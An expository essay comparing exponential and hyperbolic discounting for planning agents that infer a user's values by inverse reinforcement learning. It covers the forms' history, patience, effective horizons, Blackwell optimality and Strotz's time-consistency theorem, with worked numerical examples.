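# Exponential and hyperbolic discounting for patient agents that learn from people

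## Rewards over time, policies and discount functions

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it in models of saving, psychologists use it to describe impulsive choice, and computer scientists build it into agents that plan over many steps. The two best-known rules are exponential discounting, which cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion for each further step of delay, and hyperbolic discounting, which cuts it steeply over the first steps and gently over later ones. The usual advice for an artificial agent is to discount exponentially, but much behavioural research describes people as hyperbolic discounters. This mismatch matters when an agent has to learn from people what to pursue.

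Suppose a software assistant manages a person's calendar, budget and health reminders. For some months it records that she pays for a gym but stays at home, puts off the dentist, and spends money she had meant to save. From this record the assistant has to estimate what she values, and then plan her savings and health for the next twenty years. To interpret the record, its designers have to assume how she weighs later rewards against sooner ones, because a skipped workout could mean that she cares little about her health, or that she cares a good deal but discounts later rewards steeply. They also have to choose a discounting rule for the assistant to plan with, which can differ from the one they assume for her.

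### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a task like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions (what it can do in each state), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), and rewards (numbers that measure how good each step is for the agent). "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

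Skalse and Abate (2025) give a small example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a mathematical study of what behaviour can reveal about values. In the first state, the agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it reaches a second state, where it can exercise (−16) or go home (0). If it exercises, it reaches a third state and enjoys the benefits (30). Then the episode ends. Each action has only one possible outcome, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1.

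A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Buy the membership, then exercise" is a policy, and so is "go home at once". A policy may also be random, with a fixed probability for each action. Many policies depend only on the current state, and computer scientists call these stationary. Others depend on the whole history, including how much time has passed, which some ways of discounting require.

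To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for a whole sequence of rewards. That number is the return. If the sequence is r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = d(0)·r₀ + d(1)·r₁ + d(2)·r₂ + …

where d(t) is the weight now given to a reward that arrives after a delay of t steps. The value of a policy in a given state is its expected return from there: the average over everything that chance, in the environment or in the policy itself, might bring. An agent that plans well looks for a policy with a high value, and which policy that is can depend heavily on d.

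### The discount functions

The function d is the discount function. Skalse and Abate allow it to be any function that assigns each delay a weight between 0 and 1, provided that d(0) = 1, so that an immediate reward counts in full. For exponential discounting,

d(t) = γᵗ

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The nearer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. For hyperbolic discounting,

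d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k is a positive number, and a larger k means more impatience. Economists often work with a simpler, quasi-hyperbolic function, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and whose weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β and δ between 0 and 1. The factor β makes one cut to everything that is not immediate and δ then works as γ does, so setting β = 1 brings exponential discounting back.

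The present value of a single reward is its size multiplied by the weight for its delay. For a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9 in the exponential case and k = 1 in the hyperbolic one, the figures are these:

| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 / 2 = 5 |
| 5 | 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90 | 10 / 6 ≈ 1.67 |

The hyperbolic discounter looks far less patient here, as much because of the chosen values of γ and k as because of the shape of the curves. The shape determines how much each further step of delay reduces the weight. For the exponential discounter, every step multiplies the weight by 0.9. For the hyperbolic discounter, the first step multiplies it by 1/2, the step from delay 5 to delay 6 by 6/7, and the step from delay 99 to delay 100 by 100/101, so at long delays one more step barely reduces the weight.

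In the gym example, the return from buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits, measured from the first state, is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, it is −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. Going home at once yields 0, so both agents initially prefer the gym. Only the exponential agent is sure to keep that preference after paying for the membership, because hyperbolic discounters are liable to preference reversal. They can switch to a smaller, sooner reward as it draws near.

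Hyperbolic discounting can also produce infinite returns. If a reward of 1 arrives at every step forever, the return under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. An agent cannot rank two policies by return if both returns are infinite, so Skalse and Abate prove most of their results for episodic MDPs, in which every policy reaches an end within a fixed number of steps.

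### Where the two forms came from

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential form to economics in a short 1937 article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Earlier economists had explained saving and spending by a mixture of motives. In 1834, John Rae listed the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures. Samuelson compressed all such considerations into one parameter, the discount rate ρ, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. In the step-by-step version of his discounted utility model that economists now use, utility t periods away has the weight (1/(1 + ρ))ᵗ. This is γᵗ with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11 percent per period.

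According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much utility a person gets from income, rather than to study time. He imagined someone who receives a sum of money, spends it over a period and earns interest on the rest. If this person maximises utility discounted at a constant rate, then the way she spreads her spending reveals how quickly the utility of extra income falls as her income rises. Samuelson assumed the constant rate "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", but Fievet finds no later point at which he drops the assumption.

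Samuelson cautioned against treating the model as a description of behaviour, calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind. He also did not offer it as advice, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Economists still adopted the model, both to describe behaviour and to set a standard for public policy, for instance in cost-benefit analysis. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula, not to any evidence that it was right. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans gave the model further standing by deriving it from a set of axioms, although he too did not claim that it was psychologically or normatively plausible. The origin of exponential discounting therefore lends no support to the view that a rational agent ought to use it. The stronger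 argument, which came later, is that only exponential discounting guarantees time consistency.

The hyperbolic form originated in experiments on animals. In *Impulse control in pigeons*, George Ainslie (1974) let pigeons peck a key for a small amount of food at once, or refrain and receive a larger amount after a delay. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a differently coloured key, available earlier, and a peck on this one prevented the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds pecked it consistently, which forced them to wait for the larger amount. They left it alone when it did not have that effect. Three birds is a small number, but a simple preference for sooner food does not easily explain their behaviour, because the same birds took the small amount when it was available and blocked it when it was still some time away.

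In 1975 Ainslie proposed a discount function of the form 1/t, under which the weight of a reward grows without bound as the delay shrinks to zero. Richard Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987 suggested 1/(1 + kt) instead, which gives an immediate reward a weight of 1. Mazur also worked with pigeons. He varied the delay of one food reward until a bird chose it about as often as a fixed alternative, and used many such points of indifference to trace how value falls with delay. Later researchers applied the same formula to people, and how well it fits depends a good deal on how they ask the question. These psychologists looked for a formula to fit observed choices, unlike Samuelson, who had started with a convenient formula and used it to infer utility.

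### From behaviour back to values

Samuelson's procedure inferred a utility function from observed spending. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does something similar for an MDP. It starts with the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person whose values the system is to learn, and infers a reward function that could have produced that behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting with a reward function and looking for a policy with a high return.

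To infer a demonstrator's rewards from her behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how her rewards produce her behaviour. The model specifies how she discounts, how often she fails to pick the best action, and whether she foresees her own later choices. Skalse and Abate note that most work in the field assumes the demonstrator discounts exponentially.

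An assistant's assumption about how its user discounts affects what it infers from her choices. Suppose she turns down a walk that takes effort now, with a disutility of 4, and brings a health benefit of unknown size B five steps later. If she makes no mistakes, her refusal shows that the benefit is worth less to her now than the effort. If she discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, the weight at delay 5 is about 0.59, so B is below roughly 6.8. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the weight is 1/6, so B could be anything below 24. B could then be 20, in which case a planner with γ = 0.9 would choose the walk. An assistant that wrongly assumes she discounts exponentially would rule out that benefit and might never suggest a walk again.

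### What people do and what an agent should do

Observing a person's choices can help researchers learn how she discounts, but those choices alone can't settle the normative question of how an agent acting for her should discount. The answer also depends on the system's aim. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. In imitation learning, the system only has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, so it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function matches her real preferences. If she skips the gym against those preferences, an assistant that only imitates her will reproduce that choice. In preference elicitation, the aim is to infer a reward function that does match her preferences.

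A third answer to the normative question is that we should not discount for delay at all. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who held that future pleasures and pains should move us as much as present ones, once we have allowed for their uncertainty. On that view, a reward that is certain should keep its full value however late it arrives (γ = 1), and even exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 is a failing.

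Frederick and colleagues distinguish "time discounting" from "time preference". Time discounting means caring less about a later consequence for any reason, including the risk that it never comes and the chance that one's tastes will change, so it would include Jevons's allowance for uncertainty. Time preference is the narrower preference for having utility now instead of later. We can't tell the two apart from a fitted value of k. The assistant's user may have skipped the gym out of impatience, or because she expected to move away before she benefited from the exercise. A good plan for her should probably take account of the move, but it is much less clear whether it should copy her impatience.

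The planner learns its reward function through the behavioural model, which relies on the empirical answer, and then discounts those rewards according to the normative answer. If the model is wrong about how the user discounts, the error carries over into her twenty-year plan, however well the designers chose the planner's own discount function.

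## Which discount function is more patient

Which discount function is more patient depends on the length of the delay and on what "patient" means. People who recommend exponential discounting often claim that an exponential agent is more patient than a hyperbolic one. The earlier table, which compared γ = 0.9 with k = 1, seems to support this claim, but it only covers delays of up to five steps.

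Patience could mean the weight an agent gives to rewards in the far future. It could also mean the agent's willingness, in its current choice, to wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one sooner. Or it could mean how long the agent actually waits, since it can plan to wait and then change its mind. An agent can be patient in one of these ways and impatient in another.

### Weight on the far future

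For γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the weights at longer delays are these:

| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.091 |
| 33 | 0.0309 | 0.0294 |
| 34 | 0.0278 | 0.0286 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0099 |

The curves cross between delays of 33 and 34 steps. At longer delays, the hyperbolic agent gives the future more weight than the exponential agent does. At 100 steps, its weight is about 370 times as large.

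A larger γ postpones the delay at which the exponential weight falls below the hyperbolic one. With k = 1, this crossing comes between 643 and 644 steps for γ = 0.99, and after roughly 9,100 steps for γ = 0.999. The exponential weight eventually becomes smaller for any γ below 1, because at long delays the hyperbolic weight only halves when the delay doubles. If γ is at or below 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 for k = 1, the hyperbolic weight is at least as large at every delay.

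### Willingness to wait

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 60 after 50 steps. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values the later reward at 60/51 ≈ 1.18, so it waits. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 60 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31, so it takes the 1. It would wait only if the later reward exceeded about 194. But a modest increase in γ to 0.93 reverses its choice, because it then values the reward of 60 at about 1.59.

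Over shorter delays, the exponential agent is often the more patient of the two. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a choice between +1 immediately and +2 after five steps. If the choice is made only once, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.18 to the exponential agent, which waits for it, but only 2/6 ≈ 0.33 to the hyperbolic agent, which takes the +1.

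Choices like these depend on the ratio between two weights, and the simplest such ratio is the step ratio, d(t + 1)/d(t). It is the fraction of a reward's weight that remains after one more step of delay. For the exponential agent it is γ at every delay. For the hyperbolic agent it is

(1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 1))

which starts at 1/(1 + k) and rises towards 1. With k = 1, as Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out, it climbs from 1/2 at t = 0 to 10/11 at t = 9. It passes 0.9 at t = 8. Beyond that point the hyperbolic agent loses less from each extra step than an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 does, although its total weight stays behind until delay 34 because it lost so much over the first few steps.

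The rising step ratio makes the hyperbolic agent impatient about imminent trade-offs and patient about distant ones. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, and then, as an alternative, $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366. If a step is a day and k = 1, the hyperbolic agent waits an extra day for 10 percent more money only when the smaller sum is more than nine days away, so it takes the $1 million in the first offer and the $1.1 million in the second. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 takes the smaller sum in both offers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is less than 1, and one with γ = 0.95 takes the larger sum in both.

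Moghimi and colleagues also built a small grid world in which this changes whole plans. The agent commits to one of six targets, whose rewards arrive after delays of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 steps, and most of the rewards are gambles. They compared exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moved the best target from delay 3 to delay 1 for an agent that cared only about expected reward. For two agents that disliked risk, it moved the best target from delay 5 to 9 and from delay 7 to 11. The exponential weight is larger at every delay in this grid, so comparing weights alone would have wrongly predicted that the risk-averse agents would be more patient with exponential discounting. Waiting from delay 5 to delay 9 reduces a reward's weight by 40 percent for the hyperbolic agent and 59 percent for the exponential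 agent.

### What the agent ends up doing

An agent that plans to wait for a distant reward may not wait when the time comes. Suppose it can have 10 after 30 steps or 15 after 32. At the start, the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values these at about 0.32 and 0.45, so it plans to wait for the 15. Once the 10 is fewer than three steps away, the agent prefers the 10, and will take it if it acts on its current preference. The exponential agent with γ = 0.9 waits for the 15, because the two extra steps always multiply the weight by 0.81, and 15 × 0.81 is more than 10.

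The choice between 1 now and 60 after 50 steps carries no such danger, because the 1 is available immediately and its discounted value can't rise any further. If the offer of 1 stays open, the discounted value of the 60 rises at every step, so the hyperbolic agent has more reason to wait as time passes.

Keeping to a plan does not make an agent patient either. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 values 15 two steps later at 3.75, so it prefers the 10 from the beginning and takes it at the end. It is consistent but very impatient. Whenever this agent would wait for the later of two positive rewards, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 would wait too, and it would also wait in some cases where the exponential agent would not. Two extra steps reduce the hyperbolic agent's weight on a reward by at most a factor of three, compared with a factor of four for γ = 0.5, and the gap grows with longer waits.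 So for some values of γ and k, the hyperbolic agent is more patient in all three respects.

An exponential agent with γ below 1 can't be more patient than a hyperbolic agent at every delay, because the hyperbolic agent eventually gives more weight to the far future. The exponential agent can still be more patient over every delay that matters for a particular task, depending on how long the task lasts and how close γ is to 1.

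### Effective horizons and infinite sums

The weights of an exponential discounter add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Computer scientists call this number the effective horizon and use it as a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. More than a third of the total weight still lies beyond the horizon when γ is 0.9 or higher. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for a firmer limit. If no reward is larger than 1, rewards from step 66 onwards add less than 0.01 to the return at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the same is true from step 917.

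The horizon is a number of steps, so we learn little from a value of γ until we know how long a step is. With γ = 0.9, the assistant that manages a person's budget and health has an effective horizon of ten days if each step is a day, and ten years if each step is a year. A γ of 0.9 per year corresponds to about 0.9997 per day.

Hyperbolic discounting has no effective horizon because its weights have no finite sum. With k = 1, the first 10 weights add up to about 2.9, the first 1,000 to 7.5 and the first million to 14.4. A hyperbolic agent therefore values a stream of 0.001 per step forever more than any finite reward today, while an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the same stream at 0.01. This makes the hyperbolic agent extremely patient about the far future, but infinite returns are of little use for planning because they can't be ranked.

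Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study a broader family of hyperbolic functions in continuous time, with weights 1/(1 + kt)ᵃ. If a is greater than 1 and the rewards have an upper bound, the value of the best policy also has an upper bound. If a is 1 or less, any stream of rewards that stays above some positive number has infinite value. The standard hyperbolic function has a = 1, the largest exponent for which this happens.

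As a different repair, Moghimi and colleagues propose capping the step ratio at a number below 1. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the agent discounts hyperbolically for the first 98 steps and exponentially after that. Both repairs make the total weight finite by reducing the weight of the distant future, so they remove some of the patience that distinguished the hyperbolic agent.

### Letting γ approach 1

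David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite MDP, one with finitely many states and actions, has at least one policy that is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. A designer who wants a patient agent therefore doesn't need to raise γ any further once it is past the threshold.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof. A policy's value from a given starting state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, because it solves a finite set of linear equations. The difference between two policies' values is therefore either zero for all γ or zero at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and at least one of them is always optimal. The ranking of these policies must therefore stop changing above some value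 of γ below 1. A policy that is optimal just above that value stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

Below that point, raising γ can change the best policy and then change it back. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent chooses once among three actions. The first brings a reward of 1 immediately. The second brings 0, then 6, then −8, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². The third brings 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first action is best when γ is below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, apart from a tie with the third at exactly 3/4. An agent with γ = 0.4 is patient enough to wait for the 6 but still discounts the later loss enough to accept it. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch back and forth like this any number of times, even with only two policies to choose from. A somewhat higher γ therefore doesn't guarantee a policy closer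 to the one a fully patient agent would choose.

They also derive a formula for a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, but it is extremely conservative. For an MDP with two states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it gives a γ of about 0.99999996, or an effective horizon of about 26 million steps. The true threshold may be much lower, and they expect tighter bounds are possible.

The main undiscounted criterion is average reward, which ranks policies by the average of their first T rewards as T goes to infinity. It uses no γ, and a reward counts equally whenever it arrives. Skalse and Abate treat averaging as an alternative to discounting, although the two coincide if every episode has the same length and the discount function is constant.

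When rewards are averaged over an infinite future, those from any finite period don't affect the average. In the gym example, the episode ends after at most three rewards, and if we count every later step as 0, every policy has a long-run average of 0. The criterion therefore can't distinguish between exercising and going home. Blackwell optimality favors exercising, because buying the membership and exercising has a positive return for any γ above about 0.59. More generally, every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average may waste any finite number of steps first.

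### An objection to discounting in continuing tasks

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is unsuited to continuing tasks, in which the agent acts indefinitely without a natural end, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. An optimal policy is usually defined as one whose discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can represent every possible policy, but agents in large environments can't. They rely on function approximation, for instance a neural network with a limited number of parameters, which has to treat many situations alike. Suppose an assistant's network can't tell busy weeks from quiet ones. One policy may then be better in busy weeks and another in quiet weeks, and the definition gives no way to decide which is best overall.

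One response is to average a policy's value over the states, which requires choosing how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues think that giving all the weight to the starting states puts too much emphasis on the beginning of an unending life. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them makes the ranking of policies the same for every γ. If we pick a state in proportion to those visits, the expected reward is the same at every later step, so the discounted value is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to the average-reward criterion, but in practice many learning algorithms become unstable there, and the critical value of γ depends on features of the environment that the designer doesn't know. They conclude that the agent should maximise average reward directly.

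This argument doesn't support hyperbolic discounting, because the equivalence with average reward requires weights with a finite sum, and Naik and colleagues note that hyperbolic weights don't have one. The argument is also weaker for a task with a definite beginning and a limited length. The assistant's job starts on the day its user installs it and can't outlast her life, so it seems reasonable to judge its plan from that first day.

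Dewanto and Gallagher share much of the criticism but explain more fully why people discount anyway. Many planning algorithms start with a guess at the value of each state and correct it repeatedly. With discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses always converge. Without discounting, the basic method may not converge. Unlike discounted methods, methods for average reward also need assumptions about which states the agent can keep returning to. A lower γ reduces the random variation in what the agent learns but adds some bias.

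They also show that γ need not be extremely close to 1. In a small navigation task, they trained agents with a range of discount factors and found a critical value of about 0.83. Agents with a γ near that value reached the best average reward sooner than agents with a γ much closer to 1, while lower values led to worse policies. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a small task where they could find the critical value by experiment, which a designer planning over twenty years could not do.

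Naik later helped develop a partial remedy for the instability, described in *Reward Centering* (2024). Every state's discounted value includes the same large component, the average reward divided by 1 − γ. If the average reward is 1, this component is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and the agent has to detect small differences between states on top of it. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward removes most of the shared component, and the benefit grows as γ approaches 1. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering removed the harm caused by adding a large constant to all rewards. Centering makes it easier to learn with a high γ, but it does not address the complaint that, under function approximation, the usual definition may not single out a best policy.

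According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), discounted algorithms for continuing tasks often set γ close to 1 to approximate a Blackwell-optimal policy. This works best when the best action in each state is clearly better than the next best, but over long horizons that difference can become too small for function approximation to detect. Moghimi and colleagues observe that researchers typically treat γ as a fixed part of the problem or as a setting to tune, with little thought for how it affects the policy, and that values near 1 can make training slow and unstable. A designer's choice of γ may therefore reflect what the algorithm can handle more than any view about how much the future should count.

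For the assistant's twenty-year plan, the choice of γ matters far more than most of the differences between exponential and hyperbolic discounting. An exponential agent is patient only if γ is close to 1. In daily steps, γ = 0.9 gives a benefit one year away a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives it 0.0027. With γ = 0.9999, the weight is 0.96 after one year and still 0.48 after twenty.

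## Why exponential discounters keep their plans

Since an agent of either kind can be patient, patience is no reason to prefer the exponential form. The main argument for that form is about consistency, and it has three premises:

- The agent ranks plans by their return, a sum of rewards weighted by a discount function.
- At every moment, it applies the same discount function afresh, counting delays from that moment.
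- A plan that it prefers now should still be the one it prefers later, if it has learned nothing new in the meantime.

If we accept all three, exponential discounting is the only option, as the economist Robert Strotz proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). The argument gives no reason to choose one γ over another.

Plans can be ranked by a sum even for people who care about the pattern of their rewards. The philosopher Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, gives the example of someone who never wants fish twice in a row, even if the second helping would be just as enjoyable. An MDP can represent this preference because the state can record the previous meal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, do this for a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes repeating either. The more serious disputes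 are about applying the function afresh and about whether inconsistency matters.

### A reversal, step by step

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6 at time 5, or skip it and receive 10 at time 7. The table shows how three different agents value the two rewards as time passes, with the value of the 6 listed first.

| Time | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Exponential, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
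| 0 | 1.00 and 1.25 | 3.54 and 4.78 | 1.01 and 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 4.86 and 6.56 | 2.94 and 2.40 |
| 5 | 6.00 and 3.33 | 6.00 and 8.10 | 6.00 and 4.90 |

At time 0, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 10, because 10/8 = 1.25 is more than 6/6 = 1. At time 3, the rewards are two and four steps away, and their discounted values are equal. At time 5, the 6 is available immediately, while the 10 is still two steps away and worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so the agent takes the 6. It changes its plan even though neither reward has changed in size and it has learned nothing new.

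Both exponential agents stick to their original choice. With γ = 0.9, the 10 is worth 1.35 times as much as the 6 at every moment, so the agent always waits. With γ = 0.7, the ratio is about 0.82, so the agent never waits. The choice changes at γ ≈ 0.775, where γ² = 0.6. The agent with γ = 0.7 is consistent, but it never prefers the larger reward, which the hyperbolic agent preferred until time 3.

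### The theorem and its proof

Strotz observed that the weight a person now gives a future pleasure can depend on how far away it is or on its calendar date. In his example, the weight he gives to drinking champagne on 26 September will probably rise as the day approaches if it depends on distance, but will stay the same if it depends only on that day being his birthday. Strotz proved that if the discount function depends on distance, only the exponential form ensures that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will always confirm it.

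He worked in continuous time, with a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period. The proof is shorter in discrete steps. Suppose an agent applies a discount function d afresh at every moment, gives some weight to every delay, and is time consistent. Pick any delay t and offer the agent a choice between a reward of x after t steps and a reward of y after t + 1 steps, with sizes that make it indifferent:

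x·d(t) = y·d(t + 1)

Once t steps have passed, x is available immediately and y is one step away. Consistency requires the agent to be indifferent still. If it now preferred one of them, we could have made the other slightly larger, so that the agent would have started with a strict preference and later reversed it. Since d(0) = 1, we get

x = y·d(1)

The first equation gives d(t + 1)/d(t) = x/y, and the second gives x/y = d(1). Therefore

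d(t + 1) = d(1)·d(t)

for every t. If we write γ for d(1), the weights are 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which is exponential discounting.

An exponential agent keeps its plans because, when n steps pass, its weights on all the remaining rewards change by the same factor, 1/γⁿ. Multiplying every plan's value by the same positive number doesn't change how the plans rank. This is also true when γ = 1, so an agent that doesn't discount at all is consistent too.

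Hyperbolic discounting fails the test because its step ratio rises with delay. In Strotz's example, an exponential discounter weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1957 as in 1956, and so has no reason to revise a decision about how much to consume in each year.

### The Bellman equation

The property that keeps an exponential agent's plans stable also makes them much easier to compute. In the return, γ is a common factor of everything after the first reward:

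G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

The part in brackets is the return that the agent will calculate when it reaches the next state. A state's value is therefore the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For an agent that always chooses the best action, this gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, E is the average over random outcomes, and maxₐ means the agent picks the action a with the highest result. The agent can work backwards from the end of an episode, one state at a time, without comparing whole plans.

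In the gym example with γ = 0.9, exercising has a value of −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 in the second state. Buying the membership is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9 in the first state, the same value we get by adding up the whole discounted sequence.

For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1 in the second state. Seen from the first state, the same two rewards are worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. No positive discount factor can turn −1 into 2. Moving back one step halves the weight of the effort but reduces the weight of the benefit by a third. The two therefore have to be discounted separately, which can't be done from the second state's value alone because it combines them into one number.

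Skalse and Abate define values that start discounting from a later delay, as if n steps had already passed. Under exponential discounting, the values for a given state are proportional to one another, so the agent needs only one per state. A hyperbolic agent needs a separate value for each n. It can use those values to work backwards and find the plan that looks best from the first state, but it may no longer prefer that plan when it reaches the second state.

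### Weights that depend on the date

Strotz's theorem applies to agents that restart their discount function at every moment. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the discount function change with the agent's age. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward arriving at time t. They prove that the agent is time consistent exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

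dₖ(t) = αₖ·d₁(t) for every t from k onwards

As the agent ages, its weights may grow or shrink, but they must all change by the same factor, so that the ratio between the weights of any two dates stays the same. The agent can therefore start with any list of weights, as long as it keeps to that list. It could count every reward up to a fixed final date in full and ignore the rest. It could even use hyperbolic weights if it always counted from time 0. The 6 and the 10 would then keep their weights of 1/6 and 1/8, and the agent would wait for the 10.

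In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) describe a consistent rule of this kind called power discounting. The weight of a reward is t⁻ᵝ, where t is the agent's age when the reward arrives and β is greater than 1. The agent's effective horizon grows as it gets older. With β = 2, the sum of the weights of present and future rewards, divided by the weight of a present reward, gives a horizon of about 10.5 steps at age 10 and 100.5 at age 100.

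Offered 6 at time 5 or 10 at time 7, this agent values the rewards at 6/25 = 0.24 and 10/49 ≈ 0.20, so it plans to take the 6 and later does. If the same rewards arrive at times 15 and 17, it values them at about 0.027 and 0.035, so it plans from the start to wait for the 10. The agent is more patient about choices that come later in its life, but it never changes its mind about a given choice.

The drawback is that the agent treats identical choices differently just because they occur at different times. Two copies started at different times could disagree about the same offer. If the assistant from the earlier example used daily steps and β = 2, a reward on its first day would count four times as much, from that day's perspective, as the same reward on its second. A designer could avoid this early impatience by starting the clock at 1,000 instead of 1, but that number would be arbitrary.

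Callender uses three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy to separate the assumptions involved. Each requires an agent's preference between two rewards to stay the same when the timing changes. For stationarity, both rewards move later by the same amount while the moment of judgement stays fixed. For invariance, the rewards and the moment of judgement all move together. For consistency, only the moment of judgement moves. Any two of these conditions imply the third.

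| Discounting | Stationarity | Invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, applied afresh | No | Yes | No |
| Power, by age | No | No | Yes |

Applying the discount function afresh means assuming invariance. Without invariance, a violation of stationarity need not lead to a reversal. For example, someone may prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. She holds both preferences today, so neither has reversed. Her preference for the later $120 will reverse only if, a year from now, she prefers $100 immediately to $120 a week later.

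One reason to want invariance is that a calendar date seems an arbitrary basis for a preference. Callender combines this with the claim that inconsistency leaves people open to exploitation. He considers this the best available case for exponential discounting but ultimately rejects it, partly because age can matter for good reasons. A person with a limited lifespan and changing capacities may reasonably discount differently at 30 and at 80. This objection is weaker for software that doesn't age in any comparable way, although an assistant should still allow for its user's age.

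In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) derives the exponential form from temporal neutrality, the view that an outcome's position in time has no importance of its own. Many supporters of this view would go further and, like Jevons, reject any preference for sooner rewards, which leaves only γ = 1.

### Small inconsistencies

An agent whose weights are only slightly inconsistent can't lose much over a short period. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss as regret, which is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, both judged at the start. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that regret is at most the total amount by which the agent's weights change from step to step, plus the difference between its first and last sets of weights, plus a remainder that can be as small as we like. Rounding errors in γ are therefore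 harmless in practice.

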